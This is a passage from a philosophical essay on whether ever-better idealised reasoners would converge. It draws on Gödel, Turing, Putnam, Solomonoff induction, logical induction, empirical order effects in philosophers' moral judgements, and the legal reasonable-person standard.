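2. Suppose T proved G. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, so T would also prove that it proves G. But this amounts to proving not-G, so T would be inconsistent.
3. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
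5. If T also proved that T is consistent, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic will presumably believe that it is consistent, and so believe something about numbers that Peano arithmetic can't prove. In his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1939, Alan Turing used this to build an endless series of theories. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes the construction as follows:

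*T₀ = T*

*Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "Tₙ is consistent"*

Each theory proves everything the previous one proves, plus at least one more statement. If T₀ proves only truths, it is consistent, so the new axiom is true and T₁ also proves only truths. The same argument applies to T₂, T₃ and so on, so every theory in the series has a better successor.

We can't end the series by combining all these theories into one. A computer could list the combined theory's axioms too, so Gödel's theorem applies to it, and we get a stronger theory by adding the claim that it is consistent. The limit of Turing's first infinite series can therefore be extended, unlike the limit of the credences that approached 0.8, which we could call the correct credence.

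However, none of these successors contradicts an earlier theory. T₁ keeps all of T₀'s theorems and settles a question that T₀ left open. A mathematician who believed only what T₀ proves would miss some truths, but her successors would never need to correct her. So Turing's construction supports the premise that every reasoner has a successor, but not the further premise that a successor may disagree with its predecessor.

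### Paths to every truth of arithmetic

In 1962, Solomon Feferman proved that a series of theories like Turing's can reach any truth of arithmetic. At each step, he added axioms stronger than the statement that the previous theory is consistent. Under these axioms, if the previous theory proves that a particular number has some property, then the number has that property. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger explain in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (2024) that every truth of arithmetic follows from Peano arithmetic if we add such axioms along a suitable path, which may pass through infinitely many stages.

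This doesn't give us a way to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. To continue past infinitely many stages, we need a program that lists the axioms accepted so far, and different programs can produce the same list. A simplified version of a trick that Turing used shows why the choice of program matters.

Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic. After each axiom, it checks whether the next even number is the sum of two primes. If it finds an even number that isn't, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.

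A program can be written to list the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and to list 0 = 1 as well if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program lists only the axioms. If we add the axiom that the program's list is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture follows almost at once, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list and make it inconsistent.

But trusting Peano arithmetic isn't enough to justify this new axiom. You also need to know that the program lists only Peano arithmetic, which is true only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, so is the new axiom. Pakhomov and colleagues observe that Turing's and Feferman's proofs both rely on descriptions of this kind. You can know that such a description picks out a natural theory only if you already know that the sentence you wanted to prove is true.

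There is also no single computable path that would settle every question like Goldbach's. Pakhomov and colleagues note that such a path would give us a consistent theory, with axioms a computer could list, that proved every true claim of this type. One of those claims would be that the theory itself is consistent, which it can't prove, by Gödel's theorem.

Feferman also showed that a single series reaches all the truths of arithmetic along some more abstract paths. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), none of these paths has a certain kind of definition, even though that kind goes well beyond the language of arithmetic, and Feferman emphasised that his results had limited significance for what we can know.

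The reasoners who looked for factors of 8,051 only had to keep trying larger numbers. But someone following Turing's series has to choose where to go next, and may need to know the answer already to choose correctly.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a philosophical conclusion from his theorem in a lecture at Brown University in 1951. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, quotes his wording. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems". (A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative.)

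Suppose an idealised mathematician has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake. If a machine could print exactly the arithmetical claims she could prove, its list would be consistent, because all her claims are true. The statement that the list is consistent would then be a truth of arithmetic, but by Gödel's theorem it would not be on the list. She could not prove it, then, or disprove it, since it is true. So either there is an arithmetical question she can't settle, or no machine could print exactly the claims she can prove.

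In *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, Koellner (2006) explains that a statement is absolutely undecidable if no justified axioms would settle it. Gödel's theorems alone don't supply an example. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but the next theory in Turing's series can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and we seem to have good reason to accept that theory. Koellner also stresses that Gödel claimed only that at least one of two things is true, that the mind isn't a machine or that some mathematical statements are absolutely undecidable, and didn't claim to have proved the first.

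Gödel did believe that the mind isn't a machine and that no arithmetical question is absolutely undecidable. Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, argues that this position presupposes a special ability to recognise recursive ordinals, which in Turing's series is roughly the ability to tell which descriptions of infinite paths are genuine. Wrigley argues that we have this ability if and only if arithmetic has no absolutely undecidable questions. If so, Gödel needs an independent reason to think that even an idealised mathematician could always recognise the right path.

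In *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms*, Timothy Williamson agrees with Gödel that no mathematical truth is absolutely unprovable. A claim is absolutely provable if someone could come to know it by ordinary mathematical means. This is roughly what mathematicians ordinarily mean by provability, and it doesn't assume that one formal system captures all of it. People can know only truths, so a provable claim must be at least possibly true. A mathematical claim that is possibly true is also actually true, because mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise.

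In *Interview with Timothy Williamson* (2021), the interviewer introduces Williamson's argument, which starts with any mathematical truth A that is beyond our present methods. Roughly, Williamson imagines creatures who evolved to find A as obvious as we find 1 + 1 = 2, and who therefore accept it as an axiom. A couldn't have been false, and the creatures couldn't easily have believed something else instead, so they are safe from error in the way Williamson thinks knowledge requires. They therefore know A, and they can prove it in one line by stating it.

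Evolving to find something obvious may seem too easy a way to prove it. Other creatures could find not-A just as obvious and be equally unable to defend it. Williamson can answer that they wouldn't know not-A, because it is false. But then A's truth explains why the first creatures are good judges of A, so their judgement doesn't make A true. If Williamson is right, every mathematical truth is provable by some possible mathematician, but a realist can accept that. It also doesn't help *us* decide which creatures to believe.

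### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam found a similar problem for prediction in 1963. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted rules that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, describes Putnam's two requirements: the rules should eventually detect any pattern a computer could produce, and a computer should be able to follow them. Putnam proved that no rules meet both requirements.

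Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and gives a probability for each next bit. We can take P to be Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1 this probability:

*(number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2)*

We build a sequence to defeat P. Before each bit, we work out P's probability for a 1. If it is more than 1/2, we make the next bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. That raises the probability to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. The probability returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. It then rises to 3/5, so the fourth bit is 0.

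The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The pattern is easy to spot, but P never assigns more than a 50% chance to the bit that comes next.

A cleverer predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats it. The construction works against any predictor whose probabilities we can compute. We can also program a second predictor, Q, that computes P's probability at each step and assigns probability 1 to the bit our construction will choose, so Q predicts every bit of the sequence correctly.

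Q isn't a better predictor than P in general, though. It assigns probability 1 to every bit it predicts, so on any other sequence it will eventually assign probability 1 to a wrong bit. We can mix P and Q to get a proper successor to P.

### The price of a mixture

A standard way to score predictors is logarithmic loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that came up, it loses

*−log₂ p*

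bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and a probability of 0 costs infinitely many. On the sequence that we built against it, P loses at least one bit each time, or at least 100 bits over the first 100 places, while Q loses nothing.

Let P(x) be the probability that P gives to a whole sequence x, which we get by multiplying its probabilities for the successive bits. The equal mixture M is:

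*M(x) = ½P(x) + ½Q(x)*

M(x) is at least half of P(x), and halving a probability adds exactly one bit to the loss. So M's total loss is at most one bit more than P's, however long the sequence is. The same bound holds for Q, so M loses at most one bit more than whichever of them does better.

For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, Laplace's rule gives:

*P(x) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30*

This is a loss of about 4.9 bits. Q(x) is 1, so M(x) is 31/60 and M loses only about 0.95 bits. M now gives Q a weight of 30/31, and gives a probability of about 98% that the next bit will be a 1.

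M is a much better successor to P than Q is, because it never does much worse than P and can do better by any amount. But M is computable, so we can build a sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step. P and Q must also do badly on that sequence, because M's total loss is never more than one bit above either of theirs. We can then add a third predictor that gets the new sequence right, and repeat the process without end.

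A computer could carry out these steps, so we could mix all the resulting predictors with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But this mixture would also be computable, so it would have a successor too, much like the theory that combined Turing's first infinite series.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious mixture in 1964, which can include every computable predictor. There are infinitely many, but we can number them and give each a positive weight so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that such a mixture never loses more than this many extra bits compared with predictor number i, whose weight is w(i):

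*−log₂ w(i)*

For example, if the tenth predictor has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most ten bits more than that predictor, even over a billion predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) cites bounds on the mixture's errors as evidence that it performs excellently in general.

But the mixture is not computable. Some programs run forever without producing a prediction, and no program can list all the computable predictors while leaving out the programs that never finish. So the mixture meets Putnam's first requirement but not his second.

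Leonid Levin developed a version that includes programs that may never finish. We can approximate the probabilities it gives to whole sequences with estimates that only rise. The class of predictors that we can approximate this way is larger than the class of computable predictors. Unlike that class, it contains a mixture of all its members, so it seems to have a best member.

Sterkenburg finds a flaw in this solution. To predict a 1 after the sequence x, we need the probability of x followed by 1, divided by the probability of x. Our estimates of both numbers keep rising, so our estimate of the ratio can go up or down. It eventually converges, as the verdicts did in Pollock's defeasible enumeration, but we can't tell how close it is to its limit. If we count predictors of this weaker kind as possible reasoners, a version of Putnam's argument shows that none of them is best either. Sterkenburg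 shows that the same problem arises at every level of a standard hierarchy of weaker and weaker notions of computability.

In practice, someone using Solomonoff's predictor would have to stop at some approximation and predict from it. If a computer could decide when to stop, the whole method would be computable, and Putnam's construction would defeat it.

The advice to treat the predictor as an ideal to approximate rules out very little. Different choices of programming language give different versions of the ideal, and Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to one of them. Defenders often answer that the different versions agree in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that no computable approximation shares this long-run behaviour, so defenders can't appeal to both approximation and long-run agreement.

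Putnam thought that his argument doesn't apply to ordinary science. A scientist can accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and she will eventually settle on the true one if somebody proposes it. But like the mathematician choosing a path, she then needs someone else to supply what her method can't. Colleagues who could be relied on to propose every computable hypothesis and nothing else would be doing something no computer can do. Sterkenburg adds that Carnap's methods would do just as well with the same help.

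### Logical induction

The ideal reasoner of epistemology is certain of every truth of logic, and perhaps of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if she is certain of all the truths of arithmetic and of no falsehoods, then no formula of arithmetic can define her credences, and so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also let us define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The paper also weakens the requirements, defining her credences in terms of what is provable, and finds credences that arithmetic can define but a computer still can't calculate.

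*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard that a computer can meet. It describes a program that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities day by day. The program needn't give every theorem probability 1 from the start.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same group, explains the standard by comparing it to a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The program's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that day. Traders try to make money from its mistakes. Very roughly, the program is a logical inductor if no trader who works in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits. (Working in polynomial time means that on day n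 the trader takes no more than some fixed power of n steps, such as n³.)

Suppose a market trades shares in a new claim each day about a distant digit of pi, such as "this digit is a 7", and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. About a tenth of these claims are true, but no fast method predicts which. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader who sold a share each day would make about 20 cents a share on average, and his profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to set the price at about 10 cents.

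The program works a little like the predictors' mixture. It pools the traders, gives each a limited budget, and calculates prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. The pooling is possible because a computer can list the polynomial-time traders by putting a time limit on each program, whereas it can't list all the computable predictors. Calculating the prices takes much longer than any trader is allowed, so the logical inductor doesn't belong to the class of traders that can't exploit it.

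This leaves out slower traders, some of whom could beat the market. Suppose that on each day n the market offers a share that pays $1 if a given program prints 1 after 2ⁿ steps, and that no fast trader can do better than guess. The price could stay near 50 cents. A trader with time to run the program would know each answer and could make about 50 cents a day without risk. We could require prices that she can't beat either, but traders with even more time could then beat them.

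The standard also allows any finite loss, so a logical inductor could give foolish prices for its first million days, as long as traders couldn't profit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it can eventually learn patterns in the outside world, but it needs "enough time to think". By Putnam's argument, no computer could calculate in advance how much time is enough for every pattern.

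The definition of a logical inductor therefore makes "undefeated" precise by specifying which opponents may try to defeat the inductor. To do the same for the critic's objection to the council's speed camera, we would have to specify which objectors count and how long they may spend on it. A time limit might be reasonable for a council meeting, but it would be strange if the strength of an argument depended on one.

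### Why these proofs don't carry over to ethics

Gödel's and Putnam's theorems concern reasoners that a computer could imitate, and Firth never required that a computer could imitate his ideal observer. The theorems also rely on an exact definition of "better". One theory is better than another if it proves more truths and no falsehoods, and one predictor is better than another if it loses fewer bits. Nobody has a comparable way to score moral judges. After a year we can score people's forecasts of accidents at the junction, but no later observation will show who was right about whether the objection refuted the council's argument.

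If we add to Peano arithmetic the claim that it is consistent, the resulting theory proves new truths about numbers. Adding such a claim doesn't seem to help much in ethics. A slaveholder who added that his moral opinions were consistent might be right about that, but he would be no closer to seeing what was wrong with them.

Putnam's construction is even harder to repeat for moral judgement. We would have to describe a moral case to an ideal judge, work out her verdict, and then make the opposite verdict correct. We can do this with bits because a sequence can contain any bits we like, but we can't make it right to break a promise just because she is about to call it wrong. If her verdicts make moral judgements correct, she is never mistaken. Otherwise, the correct answers are out of our control and may always match hers.

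## Whether better reasoners would agree

Moral answers can match an ideal judge's verdicts only if there is one set of verdicts to match. The best reply to the successor regress has a similar weakness. It replaces the final judge with the limit of the verdicts of better and better reasoners. That limit exists only if the verdicts eventually settle, and it gives everyone the same standard only if they settle on the same answer regardless of who reasons and how, which philosophers call convergence.

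Suppose a councillor called Maya spends years thinking about whether the critic's objection refutes the argument for the speed camera. Convergence could fail in three ways:

- Maya never settles. Every year she notices something that reverses her verdict of the year before.
- Maya settles, but her verdict depends on her route. If she reads the critic's report before the council's, she ends up sure that the objection succeeds, and otherwise she ends up sure that it fails.
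- Maya would reach the same verdict by any route, and so would the critic, but they reach different ones.

If Maya never settles, her verdicts have no limit. If her route matters, each route has a limit, but "what Maya would think in the end" doesn't pick out one of them. And if she and the critic reliably end up disagreeing, each has a standard but they don't share it. (For a realist, all this would show only that some of these reasoners were worse at finding the answer than they seemed.)

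Wright could hope that people who disagree will pool their information, which helps if they have read different reports. But the Maya who read the critic's report first and the Maya who read it second have read the same pages, so neither has information the other lacks.

### When order makes no difference

Some ideal reasoners' conclusions can't depend on their route in this way. In the museum case, the ideal reasoner began with even odds on Anna and Ben, and Ben's hair was nine times as likely to be there if he was the thief. Suppose a witness also saw somebody of Anna's height, which is three times as likely if Anna was the thief, and the two clues are otherwise unconnected. If the reasoner hears about the hair first, her odds on Ben rise from even to 9 to 1, then fall to 3 to 1. If she hears the witness first, they fall to 1 to 3, then rise to 3 to 1. Either way, her credence in Ben's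 guilt is 75%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Evidence can also bring people who start with very different views closer to agreement. For example, the figures from each new junction might be twice as likely if speed cameras work as they are if cameras do nothing. Ten such junctions would multiply everyone's odds that cameras work by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who started with a credence of 1% that cameras work would end at about 91%, and someone who started at 99% would be almost certain.

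But this works only if both people agree on how strongly the figures favour cameras. The critic thinks that accidents would fall after a freak year anyway, so she may consider the figures equally likely whether or not cameras work. Figures from ten junctions, or ten thousand, would then not change her view. She and the council could still agree on a better test, such as a comparison with junctions that got no camera. If they disagreed about what is worth wanting, it is much less clear what a better test would be. As *On the limits of idealized values* points out, people who think that facts can't tell you what to want for its own sake have no reason to expect that knowing all the facts would.

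### The novel that makes you selfish

Carlsmith thinks that much of what people value depends on the order in which they happen to encounter people and ideas. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to move to Delaware. You go with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met somebody else first, you might have ended up with quite different ideals.

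Idealised versions of the same person could also disagree. Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, an idealised version of himself who has read every book and had every experience. But Galaxy Joe had to read the books in some order, and another Galaxy Joe who read them in a different order could be just as well informed and want a different world.

Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. Suppose you consider yourself an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. You may well call it brainwashing now, even though after reading it you would say that it had shown you a better way to live. A realist can say that which description is right depends on whether egoism is true. Someone who thinks that your idealised self's opinion *makes* things valuable for you has to decide whether your idealised self has read the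 novel, and can't decide by asking which answer is correct.

One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a pattern of flashing pixels could make you believe anything, you have good reason not to trust it. Carlsmith finds two problems with this test. First, it rules out too much. You would probably have loved a different home town if you had grown up there, but few people regard that love as the result of manipulation. Second, it fails to rule out the novel, which might persuade you only because of what it says about egoism.

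He also mentions a possible idea so seductive that it takes over every version of you on the way to full information, whatever route you take. All your idealised selves would then agree, but we might still want to say they had gone wrong. So convergence may not be enough for correctness, even if a shared standard requires it.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have a standard method for dealing with conflicts among their own opinions, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In Norman Daniels's description, quoted in Potter's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2010), you work back and forth between your judgements about particular cases, the principles you think govern them, and any wider theories that bear on both. You revise any of these as needed until they fit together.

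Carlsmith's example of Giovanni shows what this involves. Giovanni believes three things:

*A. It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you in order to save an expensive suit.*

*B. It is fine to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.*

*C. There is no morally relevant difference between these cases.*

They can't all be true. If Giovanni had to give one up, it would be C.

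A crude reasoner might consider the claims one at a time and accept each unless it contradicts those she has already accepted. She will always accept the first two and reject the last. She rejects A in two of the six possible orders, B in two and C in two, and her final opinions are consistent every time.

Reflective equilibrium is less crude, because you can revise earlier opinions. But consistency alone doesn't determine which of the three opinions to revise. Someone who likes simple principles will probably give up B, while someone who trusts her reactions to cases will probably give up C. Carlsmith asks how much weight each consideration should get, and if there are no independent moral facts, it is hard to see what could settle this.

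Richard Brandt had a different objection, which philosophers call "garbage in, garbage out". Prejudices can be made coherent and still be prejudices. A slaveholder could adjust his principles to fit his opinion that slavery is acceptable, until all his beliefs supported one another.

Rawls tried to exclude unreliable judgements by starting only with considered ones, which people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. Daniels added that moral opinions must also fit our best theories about people and societies. This would help correct a slaveholder who relied on false beliefs about what slaves were capable of, but it would help less if he simply didn't care about them. Brandt preferred to ask which of our desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts, but this test also starts with the desires people happen to have.

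Potter recommends the method but rejects the theory that moral opinions are justified by being coherent. He argues that people with the same facts and the same commitment to reasoning well can still apply a moral concept differently, and then nothing remains to settle which of them is right. His position seems sensible. Brandt's objection is a good reason to doubt that coherence could make opinions correct, but not to stop revising them, since every method has to begin with some opinions.

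### What order does to philosophers

The order in which actual experts see moral cases can affect their judgements. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People who saw Push first were more likely to judge the two acts equally bad. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in other people.

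At the end, the participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use it to explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46% of those who had seen Push first did. Some participants had also judged a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills somebody and one who doesn't. When both pairs came in the orders that encouraged people to see a difference, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite orders. Even among those with a PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

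In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect of order. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people took but didn't detectably reduce the effect. Overall, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. Order affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about as much as it affected the others.

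The participants also chose between two plans for responding to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save 200. Some participants read the same plans described by how many people would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% did when they read about people dying. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

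An order effect isn't always a mistake, because people may learn something from Push that gives them a reason to rate Switch differently. The question about double effect is a better test, since everyone answered it after seeing both cases. But the second study didn't reproduce the order effect on that question, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or a similar case first. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding. However, 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems, so they probably had little to learn from another one.

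The gap between 24% and 45% also suggests only that at least about a fifth of people would have answered differently if the order had changed, so most may have had stable opinions.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five other effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their stricter criterion, the philosophers showed only one, a version of the effect in the disease case. Laypeople's answers about diverting a shark also depended on whether the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. But the overall difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result wouldn't be either after correcting for the number of effects tested. Expertise may reduce some of these effects, but nobody seems able to predict which ones.

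### What philosophers believe

Philosophers also disagree when nobody is manipulating them. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2009, about 56% of the 931 respondents, all from leading departments, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% towards anti-realism. In 2020, with 1,785 respondents from a wider range of departments, the figures were about 62% and 26%. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether aesthetic value is objective. In the trolley cases, about 63% would flip the switch to save five people, and 22% would push the man.

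Philosophers agree about some things. In both surveys, about four in five accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it. Bourget and Chalmers mostly asked questions that philosophers still argue over, so their results probably understate how much philosophers agree. A survey of mathematicians would also find disagreement if it asked only about unsolved problems.

### From experts to ideal judges

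None of these people is an ideal judge, so it isn't obvious what they tell us about one. Firth's observer is consistent by definition, so he would rate Switch the same way whichever case he saw first. In the 2015 study, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Making the observer consistent removes this effect of order but doesn't determine which rating he gives, since he would be consistent if he always answered 3 or always answered 4.

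The experiments weaken one reason for optimism. If moderate amounts of training, familiarity and reflection don't visibly steady people's verdicts, we have less evidence that much larger amounts would make them perfectly steady. But 15 seconds is not much reflection. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of ethics against sceptics who rely on these studies, partly by asking what expertise with thought experiments requires. The studies didn't test the verdicts a philosopher might reach after comparing dozens of cases over several years and reading critics' objections to what she says about them.

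The surveys are also weak evidence about ideal judges, because philosophers have read different books and made different mistakes, and ideal judges wouldn't have. But philosophers have argued about some of these questions for over two thousand years, and nobody has identified a missing fact that would make the two sides agree. It seems reasonable to be fairly unsure whether ideal judges would agree about ethics, and more confident that they would agree about whether 8,051 is prime.

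### Mistakes that improvement can't reach

If people could settle permanently on different moral opinions, someone might wonder whether hers would be wrong. Simon Blackburn's account of moral error has trouble with this thought.

Blackburn holds that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe independent moral facts. He wants to explain how people can still sensibly worry that their attitudes are mistaken. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he says he admires qualities such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be smug to assume he never does the same. So when he thinks he might be wrong, he is thinking that improving in these respects might change his mind.

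Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that this makes people smug in another way. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. My moral belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to give it up.
2. If my belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
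3. So my stable moral beliefs can't be mistaken.
4. Other people's stable beliefs can be mistaken, because I can disapprove of a belief however firmly someone holds it.

Suppose a man thinks that the suffering of strangers doesn't matter, and nothing he would regard as an improvement would change his mind. I can say that he is wrong. But I seem to know, without examining any of my beliefs, that I could never be wrong in the way he is, and he can use the same argument about himself.

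A defender of Blackburn might say that none of us knows which of our beliefs are stable, so the argument gives us no reason to be less humble in practice. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Egan, because people can apparently fear that they are so badly wrong that no amount of reflection would help, and Blackburn's account shouldn't make that fear unintelligible.

Blackburn himself replies, in *Truth, Beauty and Goodness* (2009), that he never claimed that a belief must be true if nothing he could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it, since his ideas about what counts as an improvement might be defective too. In effect he rejects step 2. Even if his belief is stable, a real improvement that he wouldn't recognise as one might lead him to give it up. If we ask what a real improvement is, Blackburn can answer that this is another moral question, which we have to settle with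 the moral standards we have. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain error in terms of anything more basic.

Other expressivists can give up the definition altogether. When I worry that I am wrong to eat meat, I am worrying that eating meat is wrong, not predicting my future opinions. These expressivists then have to explain how someone can be unsure whether an act is wrong if thinking it wrong is just having an attitude. This problem seems preferable, since they had to explain moral uncertainty anyway.

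Egan's argument causes more trouble for philosophers who say that a correct opinion *means* one that would survive every improvement in the person who holds it. They need some improvement that would change the mind of a man who doesn't care about strangers. If there isn't one, they must either accept his opinion as correct or say that no opinion on the subject is correct.

### Four responses to lasting disagreement

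Hume thought some differences in taste were blameless, and he traced them to temperament or to the customs of a particular time and country. He saw no fault in preferring Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and he compared choosing a favourite author to choosing a friend. But if a poem presented vicious behaviour without any sign of blame, he counted that as a real defect and refused to adopt the poet's attitude in order to enjoy it.

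Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, defines correct judgement in a way that allows it to vary between people. On his account, a person applies a concept to an object correctly if and only if she would respond to the object in a certain way in favourable conditions. For "funny", the response is amusement. So one guest can be right that a joke told at dinner is funny while another is right that it isn't, much as "my uncle" correctly applies to different men for different people. A guest can still be mistaken, since toothache may lead her to call a joke unfunny that would have amused her in favourable conditions.

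Kölbel thinks that "red" fits the schema too. But he argues that the concept of red requires competent people to agree, at least roughly, in favourable conditions, whereas the concept of beauty does not. He finds the case for treating moral judgements like judgements of beauty much less clear. In the speed camera case, his schema would allow the critic to be right that her objection refutes the argument and Maya to be right that it doesn't. This is hard to accept, because they seem to be discussing the same argument, and the council needs to know how good that argument is.

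A stricter response counts a judgement as correct only if *all* ideal judges would make it, which is one way to read Firth's phrase "any ideal observer". Suppose that Giovanni's three claims divide the ideal judges as they divided the crude reasoner, so that a third of the judges reject each claim. All the judges agree that at least one claim is false, so that judgement is correct. But they do not all reject the same claim, so none of the three is definitely the false one.

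Requiring only a majority of the judges to agree makes the problem worse. Two thirds of them could accept A, two thirds B and two thirds C, even though the three claims cannot all be true. All three would then count as correct.

Requiring all ideal judges to agree before a judgement counts as correct avoids contradictions, but it lets a single eccentric judge veto almost anything. Carlsmith admits that there could be a perfectly coherent being who wants as much suffering as possible. If that being counts as an ideal judge, "suffering is bad" isn't correct by this standard. We could require ideal judges to have normal human psychology, as Firth did, but then the standard depends on how much normal humans have in common.

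Finally, we could accept that some questions have no definite answer. Carlsmith compares this to baldness, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person needs not to be. His idealised selves might disagree about which strange and wonderful world to create, but he could still reasonably think that any of them would create a better one than he would without further reflection. This is easier to accept when the judges differ over details. If they disagreed about whether strangers' suffering matters at all, most people wouldn't be satisfied with the answer that the question is vague.

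The speed camera case may be more like the question of who counts as bald. Ideal judges would probably agree about how much the critic's objection weakens the council's evidence, but they might never agree on how weak evidence has to be before an objection counts as a refutation.

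## Idealised judges in the grading of real answers

Courts, examiners and software developers have to grade answers without knowing whether ideal judges would agree about them. When they have no answer key, they often appeal to a hypothetical judge slightly better than the people available.

### The reasonable person

English and American courts have used a judge of this kind since the nineteenth century. Roughly, someone is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, stresses that the reasonable person differs from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving, which the reasonable person never does. But unlike Firth's observer, the reasonable person knows only what we could expect a sensible person to know.

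A defendant named Menlove built a haystack beside his neighbour's land. The neighbour warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, but Menlove said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and destroyed the neighbour's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement and shouldn't have to pay for lacking a better one. In 1837 the court decided that each man's own judgement was too variable a standard, and asked instead what a prudent man would have done.

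In contract law, the reasonable person can settle whether a contract exists. Rane describes an employee, Embry, who told the president of his company that he would leave unless it renewed his contract. The president replied "go ahead, you're all right", and later said he hadn't meant to promise anything. The court held the company to a new contract because a reasonable person would have heard a promise. That person's understanding of the words helps to make them a contract, whether or not the two men ever agreed in their own minds, so the reasonable person is close to being a constitutive standard.

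Reasonable people can also understand the same words differently. In an 1864 case, a buyer and a seller agreed on a cargo of cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but there were two ships with that name, and each said he had meant a different one. The court thought both readings equally reasonable and refused to enforce the contract. But an examiner who finds two equally reasonable readings of a question still has to give the student a mark.

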